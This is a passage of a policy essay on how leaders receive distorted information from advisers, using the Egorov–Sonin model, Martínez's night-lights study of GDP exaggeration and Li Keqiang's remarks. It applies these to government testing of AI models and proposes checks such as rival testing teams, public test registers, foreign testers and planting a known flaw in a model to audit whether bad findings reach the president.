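The more secure a ruler is, the more competent an adviser he can trust. If only one plot in ten would succeed, he can trust an adviser who is right up to 90% of the time. If half would succeed, an adviser who is right more than half the time is a threat. Egorov and Sonin conclude that weak rulers have the strongest reason to surround themselves with mediocre people. Higher pay for loyalty would raise the limit on an adviser's accuracy, in this example from 70% to 87.5% if the reward were 150. But this only works if the adviser believes the ruler will pay, and he may doubt it because no court can force a dictator to keep his promise.

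An American president faces elections and courts, and the head of a testing centre can't overthrow him as a vizier might overthrow a ruler. But an expert can embarrass him by resigning or publishing at the wrong moment, and a more respected expert can do more damage. Burns's removal partly fits the model, since the reported objection was to his former employer and not his ability. The choice of Fall to replace him fits less well, because Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, so the administration did not simply pick someone mediocre. It was also reasonable to object to Burns, because he would have tested the products of a company he had just left and those of its rivals.

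### Growth figures and the view from space

Official economic statistics offer a rare chance to measure how far governments bend their figures. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez compared countries' reported economic growth with the change in their brightness at night, as satellites recorded it. As an economy grows, it usually gives off more light, and a statistics office can't edit the satellite's record. The study covered 184 countries between 1992 and 2013 and used Freedom House's ratings of political freedom. In simplified form, it estimated:

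reported growth = (*a* + *b* × lack of freedom) × growth in light

If every government reported equally honestly, and light tracked growth equally well everywhere, *b* would be zero. Martínez found that *b* was positive, so the same increase in light went with more reported growth in less free countries. The estimates imply that the most autocratic governments overstate yearly growth by as much as 35%, in which case a reported 4% would mean actual growth of about 3%.

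Light is an imperfect measure, though. A new factory may brighten the sky more than a new insurance company that adds as much to the economy, and the older satellites could not register further growth in city centres that were already very bright. Autocracies might also differ from democracies in ways that affect light but not honesty. Martínez allowed for many such differences, including wealth, urbanisation and the mix of industries, and the pattern remained. It was stronger where governments had more to gain by exaggerating, and in the parts of GDP that are hardest for outsiders to verify. Differences in lighting can't easily explain these details. But the 35% is an upper estimate for autocracies as a group, and can't show that any one country's figures are false.

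The study also can't show whether the rulers were deceived, because some may have ordered the false figures. In other cases, officials inflate the numbers they send to their superiors. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who then ran China's Liaoning province and later became premier, told the American ambassador that local growth figures were "man-made", according to a leaked diplomatic cable. He preferred to watch electricity use, rail freight and bank lending. In 2017 the province admitted that its officials had faked budget figures from 2011 to 2014.

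Li protected himself by using numbers that people kept for other reasons and had less motive to alter. For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably a record kept by someone outside the testing system, such as a hacked company's account of an attack.

### Remedies and how to capture them

A leader could have two teams test the same model without seeing each other's results. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) gives a reason to reward the teams for arguing opposite sides. A single investigator who finds good evidence both for and against a decision may look as if he has found nothing, which makes him hard to reward. It is easier to pay one team for finding danger and another for finding that the danger is exaggerated. The United States could use the NSA and the centre as its two teams. But if one official can dismiss both directors, they may both report what he wants to hear. Teams that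 answer to rival officials, as Cairncross and Bessent seemed to be in June, may instead use every result against the other side. The leader would do better to agree with both teams beforehand on what result would count as dangerous.

Publication lets outsiders look for mistakes, but whoever controls it can publish selectively, just as a developer's staff can choose which score to announce. If a centre tests 20 models and withholds the reports on the five that did badly, the public will get a false picture even if the other 15 reports are accurate. A public register that lists each test before it begins would show that five reports are missing, even if their contents have to stay secret. The senators' format, an open answer with a classified annex, would suit the reports themselves. Officials could still leave a test off the register by calling it "exploratory", so someone outside the centre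 should compare the register with the developers' own records.

Foreign testers are harder for a president to dismiss. The Kimi K3 paper shows that the American and British bodies can work together. The American centre also founded an international network of government testing bodies in 2024. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* reports that the network has agreed on practices for running automated tests, which makes it easier for one country to check another's work. But a foreign government that wants a trade deal may prefer to keep a bad result quiet.

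Opposition politicians have no reason to flatter the president, but they do have a reason to raise a false alarm, so their experts' findings also need checking. In August, Khanna could only ask questions, but from January his party will have the power to demand documents. The White House would take a bigger risk in misdescribing classified results if senior members of both parties had been given the same results. This check works less well if the two parties agree, for instance because both want to keep ahead of China.

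People who bring bad news also need protection, though no law can make a president listen to them. AP's two sources stayed anonymous because they feared repercussions for current staff. A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law and allow it up to $20 million a year, which would make it harder to abolish. A fixed term for the director would give more protection, but it would protect a flatterer as well as an honest expert, so the choice of director would matter even more.

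He can, however, test whether bad news reaches him. An outside group could plant a dangerous flaw in a model, give the model to his testers, and tell only him about the flaw. He would then see whether the testers found it, how long the finding took to reach him, and how much milder it had become on the way. If the testers' written report was clear but the summary he received was not, he would know to question the staff in between. He couldn't do this often, and it would fail if anyone in his office warned the testers, because officials who know they are being tested may behave better too.
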